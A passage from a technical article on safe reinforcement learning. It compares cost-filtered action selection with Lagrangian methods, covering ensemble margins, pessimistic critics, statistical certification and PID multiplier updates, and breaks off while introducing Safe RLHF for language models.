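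Unbiased errors can also defeat the filter, because the agent has many actions to choose from. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 6 under a limit of 5, and each promises more reward than any safe action. The errors in their cost estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One of these actions passes if its error is −1 or lower, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that at least one passes is

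$$1-(1-0.159)^{10}\approx 0.82 .$$

If any of the ten unsafe actions passes the cost check, the agent takes one, because they all have higher rewards than the safe actions. The critic's estimates are unbiased over all ten, but the actions that pass have an average estimated cost of about 4.5, when their true cost is 6.

The agent can allow for this by adding a margin to each estimate before comparing it with the limit. A margin of one standard deviation requires an error of −2 or lower for an unsafe action to pass, and a margin of two requires −3. The same margins also remove safe actions:

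| Probability | No margin | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 10 actions with a cost of 6 passes | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| At least one of 50 such actions passes | Above 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| A given action with a cost of 4 passes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| A given action with a cost of 3 passes | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Going from 10 candidates to 50 cancels much of the benefit of a margin, so an agent that samples more actions needs a larger one. But a larger margin also makes the agent reject more actions that are within the limit. With a margin of two standard deviations, it rejects an action with a cost of 4 in five cases out of six, although that cost is well within the limit. In the running example, where the critics are exact, a fixed margin of 2 would raise the cost estimate for "slow" from 4 to 6. The agent would wait instead, and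 its reward would fall from 4 to 2.

The figures for 50 candidates are probably too pessimistic, because similar actions tend to have similar errors. If all ten actions in the example had the same error, the probability that any of them passed would be 0.16 instead of 0.82. But the mistakes would be harder to notice, because every unsafe action would pass at once. Whether or not actions share errors, a trained critic repeats its errors each time the agent visits a state, so an agent that returns with the same budget and candidates makes the same mistake again.

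### Margins from several critics

The calculation above assumes that the designer knows the standard deviation of the errors. Wu and colleagues estimate it by training several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. If there are E critics, with estimates Q_c¹ to Q_cᴱ and mean Q̄_c, the corrected estimate is

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q_c(s,a)+k\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(Q_c^{i}(s,a)-\bar Q_c(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

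UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The square root is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, and k is the number of standard deviations added to the mean. For example, if five critics estimate 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.63. If the limit is 5, the action passes with k = 0.5, which gives a corrected estimate of 4.3, but fails with k = 2, which gives 5.3. If all five critics estimate 4, the standard deviation is 0, so the action passes for any k.

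Wu and colleagues' method, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), trains a policy using this estimate. Without the margin, CAL broke its cost limits much more often, and on two navigation tasks it never learned a policy that met them. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but too high a value also limited the reward. Adding more critics also generally lowered the cost, most clearly on a harder task.

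CAL is also designed to shrink the margin as learning progresses. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between the corrected cost estimate and the limit, which stops the policy from alternating between too much and too little caution. The agent then collects most of its data around one kind of behaviour, so the critics' cost estimates for that behaviour become more similar and the margin falls. In two tasks that Wu and colleagues examined, the differences between the critics' estimates fell towards zero and the corrected estimates approached the true costs. A smaller margin lets the agent recover some of the reward it gave up early in training.

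In a test on an advertising platform, CAL bid for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet a target return on investment for each. The platform updated the policy only once a week, so errors could persist for days. In the fourth week CAL missed the targets in 17 per cent of cases, while the four competing methods missed them in 20 to 23 per cent. CAL also generated more than twice as much as those methods in advertiser payments, which it had to maximise. The margin did not reduce reward relative to the competitors, but violations were still common.

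Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same formula when learning from fixed data in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. At each training step, their method, DRCORL, compares the current policy's corrected cost with the limit. It trains the policy to increase reward when the cost is well below the limit, to reduce cost when it is well above, and combines the two aims in between. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound improves safety by narrowing the set of policies the agent may use.

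On four running tasks with speed limits, DRCORL's costs ranged from zero to 89 per cent of the allowance. These results do not isolate the effect of the bound, because DRCORL also keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour and trains its cost critic to be pessimistic.

CAL and DRCORL both apply the upper confidence bound during training. A cost-filtered agent could apply it at each decision by keeping only actions with Q_c^UCB ≤ b. Their results are only indirect evidence for this use, because the filter effectively searches a set of candidate actions for one with a low cost estimate, which a trained policy does not do.

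### The higher or the lower of two critics

Two critics are the smallest possible ensemble, and the simplest way to combine them is to use one of the two values. FOCAL uses the higher safety estimate and QPT uses the lower cost estimate. If both critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate is about 0.56 too high on average and the lower one is 0.56 too low. In the example with ten tempting actions, the choice has a large effect:

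| Estimate used | At least one action with a cost of 6 passes | A given action with a cost of 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher of two critics | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| One critic | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Lower of two critics | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Taking the higher value works almost as well as a margin of one standard deviation and removes fewer safe actions. Taking the lower value is worse than using a single critic.

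QPT's use of the lower of two cost estimates probably comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the usual error is to overestimate rewards. The widely used algorithm TD3 corrects this by taking the lower of two reward estimates. For costs, the dangerous error is underestimation, and taking the lower estimate makes it worse. QPT also prompts its transformer for actions that fit the remaining cost allowance, so most candidates may be acceptable before the critic filters them. But the filter gives little protection against the rest, because it screens 50 candidates using the lower of two estimates.

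Even a well-chosen pair may not correct the underestimate enough. Gao and colleagues compared a cost critic based on TD3 with their own correction, described below. They found that their correction reduced the underestimate more accurately and led to lower cost and higher reward.

### Dropping the lowest predictions

Another approach is to discard the most optimistic part of what the critics predict. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, introduce COX-Q, in which each critic predicts quantiles of the total cost, as described earlier for CVaR. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all the cost critics, sorts them, drops the lowest few and trains every critic on the rest. Suppose two critics with five quantiles each produce the pooled values

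$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 6,\ 9,\ 15 .$$

Their average is 4. Dropping the two lowest raises the average to 40/8 = 5, and dropping the three lowest raises it to 5.7. The designer can therefore adjust the correction in small steps by choosing how many to drop.

On tasks where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, the trained policies had almost no cost, although the cost limit was 5 per episode. COX-Q still earned more reward than the competing methods, even without its exploration strategy, so Li and colleagues credit the critics with most of the gain. Pooling the quantiles also makes learning more stable, which may offset the reward lost to caution.

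The correction worked less well where costs were rare. In navigation tasks, most steps have zero cost, and Li and colleagues turned the truncation off because dropping too many quantiles can hold back learning. They kept the pooled quantiles and instead used an upper bound on the average of the highest ones. Early in training, the critics still underestimated cost and the agent exceeded its limit. The bias later approached zero, while the competing methods stayed too cautious or fluctuated. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, more than how the agent explores, is the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs.

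Li and colleagues' driving experiment shows that a cautious policy can lose reward without becoming safer. They trained two agents with the same type of critic but different exploration strategies to overtake on a simulated motorway. In 2,000 test drives, one agent ran out of time on 887 and collided on 97, while the other never ran out of time and collided on 99. Each agent was trained only once, so the difference between them might change in another run.

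### When all the critics are wrong together

Averaging and margins work best when the critics make different mistakes. Suppose that five critics score each of the ten tempting actions, and each critic's error still has a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel in the mean. If four fifths of the variance comes from an error that all five share, the shared part remains. Treating the standard deviation across the critics as fixed at its typical value, the probability that at least one unsafe action passes is:

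| Estimate compared with the limit | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of five critics | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | Below 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | Below 0.001 | 0.22 |

The margin fails because it is based on the spread of the critics' estimates, which reflects only the part of the error they do not share. When most of the error is shared, the standard deviation across the critics is typically 0.4, but the error in their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.9. If all of the error were shared, the margin would be zero for every k.

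Critics are likely to make the same errors on actions that are absent from the data. They usually have the same design and learn from the same records, so they may extend the same pattern to a new action. If the records show robots driving through doorways only slowly and without harm, five critics may all predict a cost near zero for driving through fast, and their agreement would reflect a shared lack of evidence about fast crossings.

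Wu and colleagues saw a related effect when the agent could still collect data. The upper bound overestimated cost early in training in a running task, but not in a navigation task where costs were rare. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of learning from so few costs. Li and colleagues point out that COX-Q may make the problem worse because all its critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so their estimates may converge for actions just outside the data. They suggest giving each critic a different fixed random function as a starting point, so that the estimates keep differing where there is no data.

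### Raising estimates where data is scarce

A critic can instead learn to be pessimistic about actions that the policy likes and the data rarely contains. DRCORL does this by subtracting a multiple α of the policy's average cost estimate from the usual training error. Lowering the total then means raising the estimates, while the squared error pulls them back towards their targets. Suppose that a table holds a separate estimate for each action, that the policy takes an action with probability π and that a fraction p of the records contain it. For a target y, the critic minimises

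$$p\,(Q_c-y)^2-\alpha\,\pi\,Q_c,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Q_c=y+\frac{\alpha\,\pi}{2p}.$$

The added amount grows as the number of records falls. If an action never appears in the data, p is zero and nothing in the formula limits how high its estimate can go. In a neural network, the estimates for similar actions would limit it somewhat. This correction does not depend on disagreement between the critics, so it can work where an ensemble fails.

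Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues introduced a related critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021). Like SQRL, their agent rejects proposed actions whose estimated probability of failure is too high. The training formula also raises the estimates for the policy's actions, but it lowers those for recorded actions at the same time. In the same simplified setting, with half the squared error as they use it, the result is

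$$Q_c=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi}{p}-1\Big).$$

This is never too low on average over the policy's own actions, but it can be too low for a particular action. The following example applies both formulas to the same cost scale, with α = 1 and a limit of 5:

| Action | Share of records | Policy's probability | True cost | DRCORL's penalty | Conservative safety critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
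| Unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |

Both formulas reject the unfamiliar action, although it is safe. The conservative safety critic also accepts the familiar action, which is unsafe. A guarantee on the policy's average therefore does not apply to a filter that evaluates each action separately, particularly if the filter picks actions the policy rarely takes.

In experiments by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, their method had fewer failures during training than the earlier methods they tested, with competitive task performance. But pessimism can also eliminate nearly all the reward. CPQ, the offline method mentioned earlier, treats actions outside the data as unsafe. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it kept a four-legged robot's cost at zero, but the robot's normalised reward was −1.01, well below the zero scored by the worst recorded episode. Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe also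 does not help if the critic is wrong about familiar ones. With another robot, CPQ's cost was almost 15 times the limit.

### Extra cost near known dangers

Gao and colleagues add cost only near places where something has already gone wrong. Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores the unsafe states from recent episodes in a compressed form. For each new state it finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates an extra cost, which they call the intrinsic cost:

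$$c^{I}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{d_i^{2}+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001 .$$

Here dᵢ is the distance between the new state and the i-th stored state. If all ten distances are zero, the extra cost is √10 ≈ 3.2. It falls to about 0.95 if they are all 0.1, and to about 0.1 if they are all 1. MICE rescales the extra cost, multiplies it by β, and adds it to the real cost in the critic's target.

The weight β changes with the critic's measured error. MICE runs the current policy, compares the estimated cost with the cost it observes, and updates

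$$\beta\leftarrow\max\Big\{\gamma^{n}\Big(\beta-\frac{\alpha\,(Q_n-Q^{*})}{c^{I}}\Big),\,0\Big\}.$$

Qₙ is the estimate after n updates, Q* is the observed discounted cost, and α is the step size. An underestimate makes Qₙ − Q* negative, which raises β, while an overestimate lowers β. The factor γⁿ shrinks the extra cost over time. Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the critic converges to the true cost in a small system where the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

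In experiments, MICE's cost estimates rose well above those of the uncorrected methods, and the remaining bias approached zero. MICE greatly reduced constraint violations during training while earning rewards similar to or higher than those of most competing methods. PID Lagrangian earned more on one running task but exceeded the cost limit.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the location of the extra cost mattered by replacing it with a uniform constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger uniform margin does not always make a learning agent safer. This may be because the constant raises the estimated cost of every state, so the critic's estimates give the policy little information about which areas are safe.

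MICE can add cost only around dangers already in its memory, so it offers little protection against the first accident of a new kind. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from recorded data when collecting unsafe examples would be too expensive. Recorded data can fill the memory, but an offline agent still cannot run its current policy to measure the error and adjust β. They also suggest storing states with a high expected total cost if the immediate cost signal is noisy. That total would normally come from a cost critic, so a dangerous state might be left out of the memory if the critic underestimates its cost.

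### What tests can certify

A designer can check a critic by comparing its predictions with what happens, as Gao and colleagues did with 1,000 episodes. The precision of this check depends on how much the cost varies between episodes. If an episode costs 50 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the average cost has a standard error of 1.5 over 100 episodes and about 0.5 over 1,000. Even 1,000 episodes cannot reliably distinguish a true average of 5 from one of 5.5.

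Such a check can also give good results when the filter is failing. In the example with ten tempting actions, the cost estimates are correct on average over all the actions, but about 1.5 too low for the unsafe actions that pass the filter. The designer should therefore measure errors on the actions that the filtered agent chooses, and separately on those with estimates just below the limit.

Distribution-free methods give a guarantee without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. One of them, conformal prediction, sets the margin from errors on fresh test cases. With 99 cases, the designer subtracts each predicted cost from the actual one, sorts the 99 differences and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next case comes from the same source, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its actual cost will be no higher than the prediction plus the margin.

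That guarantee covers a single case that the agent did not select for its low cost estimate. Suppose ten actions with high estimated rewards have fixed costs just over the limit, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the filter despite the margin. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The designer can account for this selection effect by testing the complete agent, with its filter and fallback in place.

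If n independent episodes all stay within the limit, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the true probability of exceeding it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 300 such episodes, the bound is just under 1 per cent. If the designer tries ten margins on the same episodes and keeps whichever one passes, a simple correction for the ten attempts means that about 530 such episodes are needed for the same bound.

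An average cost is much harder to certify this way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard distribution-free bound, says that if episode costs lie between 0 and R, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true average exceeds the measured one by no more than

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 per step has R = 1,000. After 1,000 test episodes, the allowance at 95 per cent confidence is about 39, which is more than most limits in the benchmarks. Reducing it to 1 would take about 1.5 million episodes. Bounds that use the measured variance can require far fewer episodes when costs vary little, but rare, high-cost accidents remain difficult to rule out.

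All these guarantees apply only to the tested agent under the tested conditions. A new cost limit changes which actions the agent can choose, so the designer has to test it again. Offline data cannot replace the test episodes, because held-out records contain only the outcomes of the recorded drivers' actions, and the agent may choose others. A designer can estimate the agent's cost from those records with techniques such as fitted Q evaluation, but Chemingui and colleagues found current techniques too unreliable to ensure safety.

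## Comparison with Lagrangian methods

The designer of a cost-filtered agent has to test the finished agent to learn how much cost it actually incurs. A Lagrangian method measures the policy's cost during training and adjusts the weight of a cost penalty until the average cost meets the limit. The trained policy normally acts without checking the limit again.

### The multiplier update

The price is the multiplier, λ. It combines reward and cost into a single score for each policy, called the Lagrangian:

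$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big).$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy's score. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this with r − λc as its reward, because λκ is the same for every policy.
2. Run the policy and measure its average episode cost, J_c.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below:

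$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-\kappa)\}.$$

The learning rate η sets how fast λ changes. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, warns that the method is sensitive to η and the initial value of λ. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if either is too small, it may exceed the cost limit.

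In the running example, "wait", "slow" and "fast" have costs of 0, 4 and 10 and rewards of 2, 4 and 12, and the limit is 5. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.06 and the agent finds the best action in every round, training goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Wait: 2 | Slow: 4 − 4λ | Fast: 12 − 10λ | Best action | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | Fast | 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.8 | 9 | Fast | 10 | 0.6 |
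| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 6 | Fast | 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | Fast | 10 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 | Wait | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | Fast | 10 | 1.2 |

From then on the agent alternates between "wait" and "fast". It never takes "slow", the action that cost-filtered selection chooses. "Slow" beats "wait" only if λ is at most 0.5, and it beats "fast" only if λ is at least 1.33, so it is not the best action at any λ. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 1, but the agent would still jump between costs of 0 and 10, because the best action switches between "wait" and "fast" at λ = 1.

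### Why the average of the rounds can be optimal

No single round in the table gives a good policy, but the average over many rounds does. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_c − κ), counting a fall as a negative rise. Adding up K rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta K}.$$

If λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero. After 100 rounds of the example, λ is 1.2 and the bound on the average excess is 1.2/(0.06 × 100) = 0.2. The agent has taken "fast" 52 times and "wait" 48 times, at an average cost of 5.2. With more rounds, the averages approach a cost of 5 and a reward of 7, which is the result of the coin toss that the filter can't find.

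To use this average, the designer has to store the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. If she deploys only the last policy, she gets "wait" or "fast", depending on when training stopped.

Duality theory explains why the average comes out at exactly the best achievable reward. A feasible policy has J_c ≤ κ, so its Lagrangian score is at least as high as its reward. The highest score over all policies, D(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, whatever λ is. In the example,

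$$D(\lambda)=\begin{cases}12-5\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\le 1,\\ 2+5\lambda & \text{if }\lambda\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The lowest of these bounds is 7, at λ = 1. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best feasible reward. For an agent that can randomise, the gap is zero, because the coin toss earns exactly 7. An agent that must commit to one action can earn at most 4, by choosing "slow", so its gap is 3.

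*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for constrained problems with discounted totals under three conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded. Some policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), as "wait" does here. The agent must be free to use any policy, including randomised ones.

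A zero duality gap usually follows from convexity, but return and cost are not convex functions of the policy. The proof therefore represents each policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these shares, and any mixture of two policies' shares is itself the occupation measure of some policy. The highest achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and together with Slater's condition this makes the gap zero.

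A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the effect of approximation. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the resulting occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, but a sufficiently flexible network can still make the loss from approximation as small as desired.

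The theorem assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a probability can lie anywhere in a range and the agent must plan for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, but it falls to zero when the range shrinks to one value. A designer who wants a policy that tolerates errors in her model therefore can't assume that some λ will solve her problem.

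Even with a zero gap, knowing the right λ may not be enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers the lack of convexity as a possible cause of difficulty and rules it out because the gap is zero. In the running example, the difficulty comes from a tie. At λ = 1, "wait" and "fast" both score 2, so every mixture of them scores 2, including the one that always takes "fast". The combined reward therefore gives the agent no reason to choose them equally often.

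### Oscillation and PID control

Practical agents change their policies gradually, so they do not jump from one action to another in a single round. Their costs can still swing above and below the limit for most of training. Let x be the probability that the agent takes "fast" rather than "wait", so that its average reward is 2 + 10x and its average cost is 10x. If the agent and λ both take small gradient steps, then in continuous time

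$$\dot x=10-10\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(10x-5),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \ddot x=-100\,\alpha\,\big(x-\tfrac12\big).$$

A dot denotes a rate of change, and α sets how fast λ changes. The last equation also describes a weight on a spring with no friction, so x keeps swinging around one half. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost has already started to fall. λ therefore peaks when the cost reaches the limit, and by then it is high enough to push the cost well below the limit.

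*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identified this pattern as a familiar fault in control engineering. The standard update makes λ a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. Building on Platt and Barr's 1988 analysis, the paper showed that any damping must come from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. Both functions are linear in the example, so they provide no damping.

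Their remedy adds two terms to the running sum. With Δ for the current excess, J_c − κ, the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) rule is

$$I\leftarrow\max\{0,\,I+\Delta\},\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{previous}})\big\}.$$

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase once the excess disappears. In the equations above, it acts as friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed because without it λ would return to zero whenever the cost met the limit, and the agent would start to exceed the limit again.

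Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments with the standard update. On a hard task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. A much higher K_I without the proportional term also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With the proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep learning the task.

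Stooke and colleagues also addressed the dependence of λ on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy doesn't change, but the right λ is ten times as large, so every coefficient in the rule must also be multiplied by 10. They rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. In a navigation task, training then ran almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Cost-filtered selection avoids this problem because it never adds reward to cost.

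Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the budget-tracking method described earlier, found no significant difference between PID and the standard update even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to a series of goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without it.

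The squared penalty that Wu and colleagues use in CAL serves the same purpose. Stooke and colleagues note that such a penalty has an effect on friction similar to that of their proportional term. It replaces λ in the policy update with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(\hat J_c-\kappa)\},$$

where Ĵ_c is the estimated cost and ρ the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the effective multiplier is 1.5 for an agent whose cost is 10 and 0.5 for one whose cost is 0. The agent doesn't have to wait for λ itself to catch up.

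A squared penalty can also make "slow" the best single action. With λ = 0 and ρ = 0.8, the penalty on "fast" is (0.8/2) × 5² = 10, which lowers its score to 2, while "slow" is within the limit and still scores 4. An agent that must commit to one action therefore chooses "slow", and λ stays at zero. The coin toss is still better if the agent can randomise, because its average cost is exactly 5 and incurs no penalty.

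### How λ behaves in recent studies

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent test of the multiplier. They trained agents on eight simulated navigation and running tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. They then chose the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with the standard update and with PID. They ran everything ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

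Counting the results in their table gives 16 combinations of task and limit:

| How the agent sets λ | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among those within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Standard update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining combination, all three exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that changing the limit can change the ranking on the same task. They tested PID in only one configuration, which they describe as the most common in practice. It had no derivative term and a K_P of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 and 1 in the main experiments of Stooke and colleagues. With a K_P of 0.0001, an excess of 20 adds only 0.002 to λ, so the comparison provides little evidence about strong damping.

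The failures of the best fixed λ are more surprising, since it came from a search over 25 values. The shape of the trade-off may partly explain them. The right λ for a given limit is the slope, at that limit, of the curve of best reward against cost, which is the extra reward that one more unit of cost allows. Where the curve is nearly straight, one λ fits a wide range of costs, just as λ = 1 fits every mixture of "wait" and "fast". Small differences between runs can then lead to very different policies. In one running task with a limit of 400, the best fixed λ gave an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

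*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and two other recent papers look for updates that need less tuning. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if it is above. A tiny change in cost can therefore move it from one extreme to the other. The remedy adds a quadratic term that makes the best λ unique and lets it change continuously. In the simplest version, with a term μλ²/2 and cost above the limit, the minimum is at

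$$\lambda=\frac{J_c-\kappa}{\mu}.$$

The drawback of this smoothness is that it can leave the cost permanently above the limit. The running example needs λ = 1, and the formula gives that value only if the cost stays at 5 + μ, above the limit. A PID rule without its integral term has the same flaw. For small problems in which the policy also gets a bonus for randomness, the paper bounds how far its own method can end up from the limit and from the best reward.

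*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control. Its update continually estimates and compensates for whatever pushes the cost away from its expected course, such as the agent's own learning. The paper criticises both the standard update and PID for needing new settings in each environment. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that two established Lagrangian methods are also sensitive to the learning rate of λ. It replaces the multiplier with a safety term that always lies between −1 and 0, whereas λ can grow without bound.

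But PID is still used. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies it to a driving agent with two reward critics and a separate cost critic.

### Errors in the cost critic

A Lagrangian agent that updates λ from measured costs can tolerate some cost errors that would make a filter fail. If a critic underestimates every cost by the same amount, all the scores Q_r − λQ_c rise equally, so the agent's choice stays the same for any λ. The same error can cause a filter to accept an unsafe action.

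The Lagrangian agent can also correct an error in scale. Suppose the critic halves every cost in the running example, so that its estimates are 0, 2 and 5:

| Method | What happens | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-filtered selection | "Fast" passes with an estimate of 5 | 10 |
| Lagrangian, λ updated from measured cost | λ rises to about 2, and the agent alternates between "wait" and "fast" | About 5 |
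| Lagrangian, λ updated from the critic | "Fast" seems to meet the limit, so λ stays at 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the agent compares 2 for "wait" with 12 − 5λ for "fast", and these are equal at λ = 2. The multiplier doubles because the costs are halved.

Only some Lagrangian methods have this protection. Stooke and colleagues update λ from the undiscounted total cost of real episodes, which is in the same units as the limit. The collision-avoidance agent instead updates λ from a moving average of estimated costs. Wu and colleagues point out that even a small estimation error can move λ in the wrong direction. For example, if the limit is 5, the true cost is 4.9 and the estimate is 5.1, λ rises when it should fall.

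Updating λ from measured costs doesn't correct critic errors that differ between actions. If the critic underestimates the cost of only one dangerous shortcut, a higher λ makes the agent avoid other costly actions first. This may be why Gao and colleagues found underestimated costs and frequent violations in PID Lagrangian training too. The agent also has to incur a cost to measure it, and in each of the first four rounds of the example it incurs twice its limit. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't measure its own cost, so it has to update λ from estimates, as in the third row.

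### Changing the limit and the cost of computation

A Lagrangian method uses the cost limit during training, while a filter uses it at each decision. Unless the designer includes the remaining budget in the agent's state, a trained Lagrangian agent can't adjust to the costs it has already incurred in an episode. For example, a robot that has used its whole budget in the first hundred steps will act as if it had used none of it, whereas a filter based on the remaining budget would become stricter.

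As with a fixed penalty, a new limit normally requires new training. The designer can avoid this by training policies for many values of λ in advance and mixing the two whose costs lie on either side of the new limit. With "wait" and "fast" already trained, she could meet a limit of 8 by taking "fast" in 80 per cent of episodes. A sweep like that of Spoor and colleagues would give her 25 policies per task but take 25 times as much computation to train. CAPS needs less computation to produce such a set because its policies share most of one network.

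*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps adjusting λ after training. An in-context agent adapts to a new task from the episodes in its input, while its network weights stay fixed. After deployment, λ typically peaked within the first three episodes, or around the tenth in a simple environment called DarkRoom, and then slowly declined. The designer still has to choose an upper bound for λ in each environment. The paper tests eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and takes the highest value up to which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of its unconstrained return. The chosen bounds ranged from 1 to 30, so a bound that suits one task may be far too high or too low for another.

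Once trained, a Lagrangian policy takes less computation to run than a filter, because it computes one action while a filter has to generate a set of candidates and score each with two critics. The two methods differ less in the computation needed for training. Stooke and colleagues also train separate reward and cost critics, since a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. Their agent therefore already provides both estimates that a filter needs, although its cost critic estimates the cost of following the Lagrangian policy after the current action.

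### Choosing among a language model's responses

Researchers also use Lagrangian methods to train language models to be both helpful and harmless. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn a high predicted reward. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict, since the more complete answer to a dangerous question may be the more harmful one.

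Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate them. Crowdworkers rank each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C. The labels give the cost a natural zero, because the model treats

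$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

as the probability that a response is unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent, a cost of 2 to 88 per cent and a cost of −3 to about 5 per cent.

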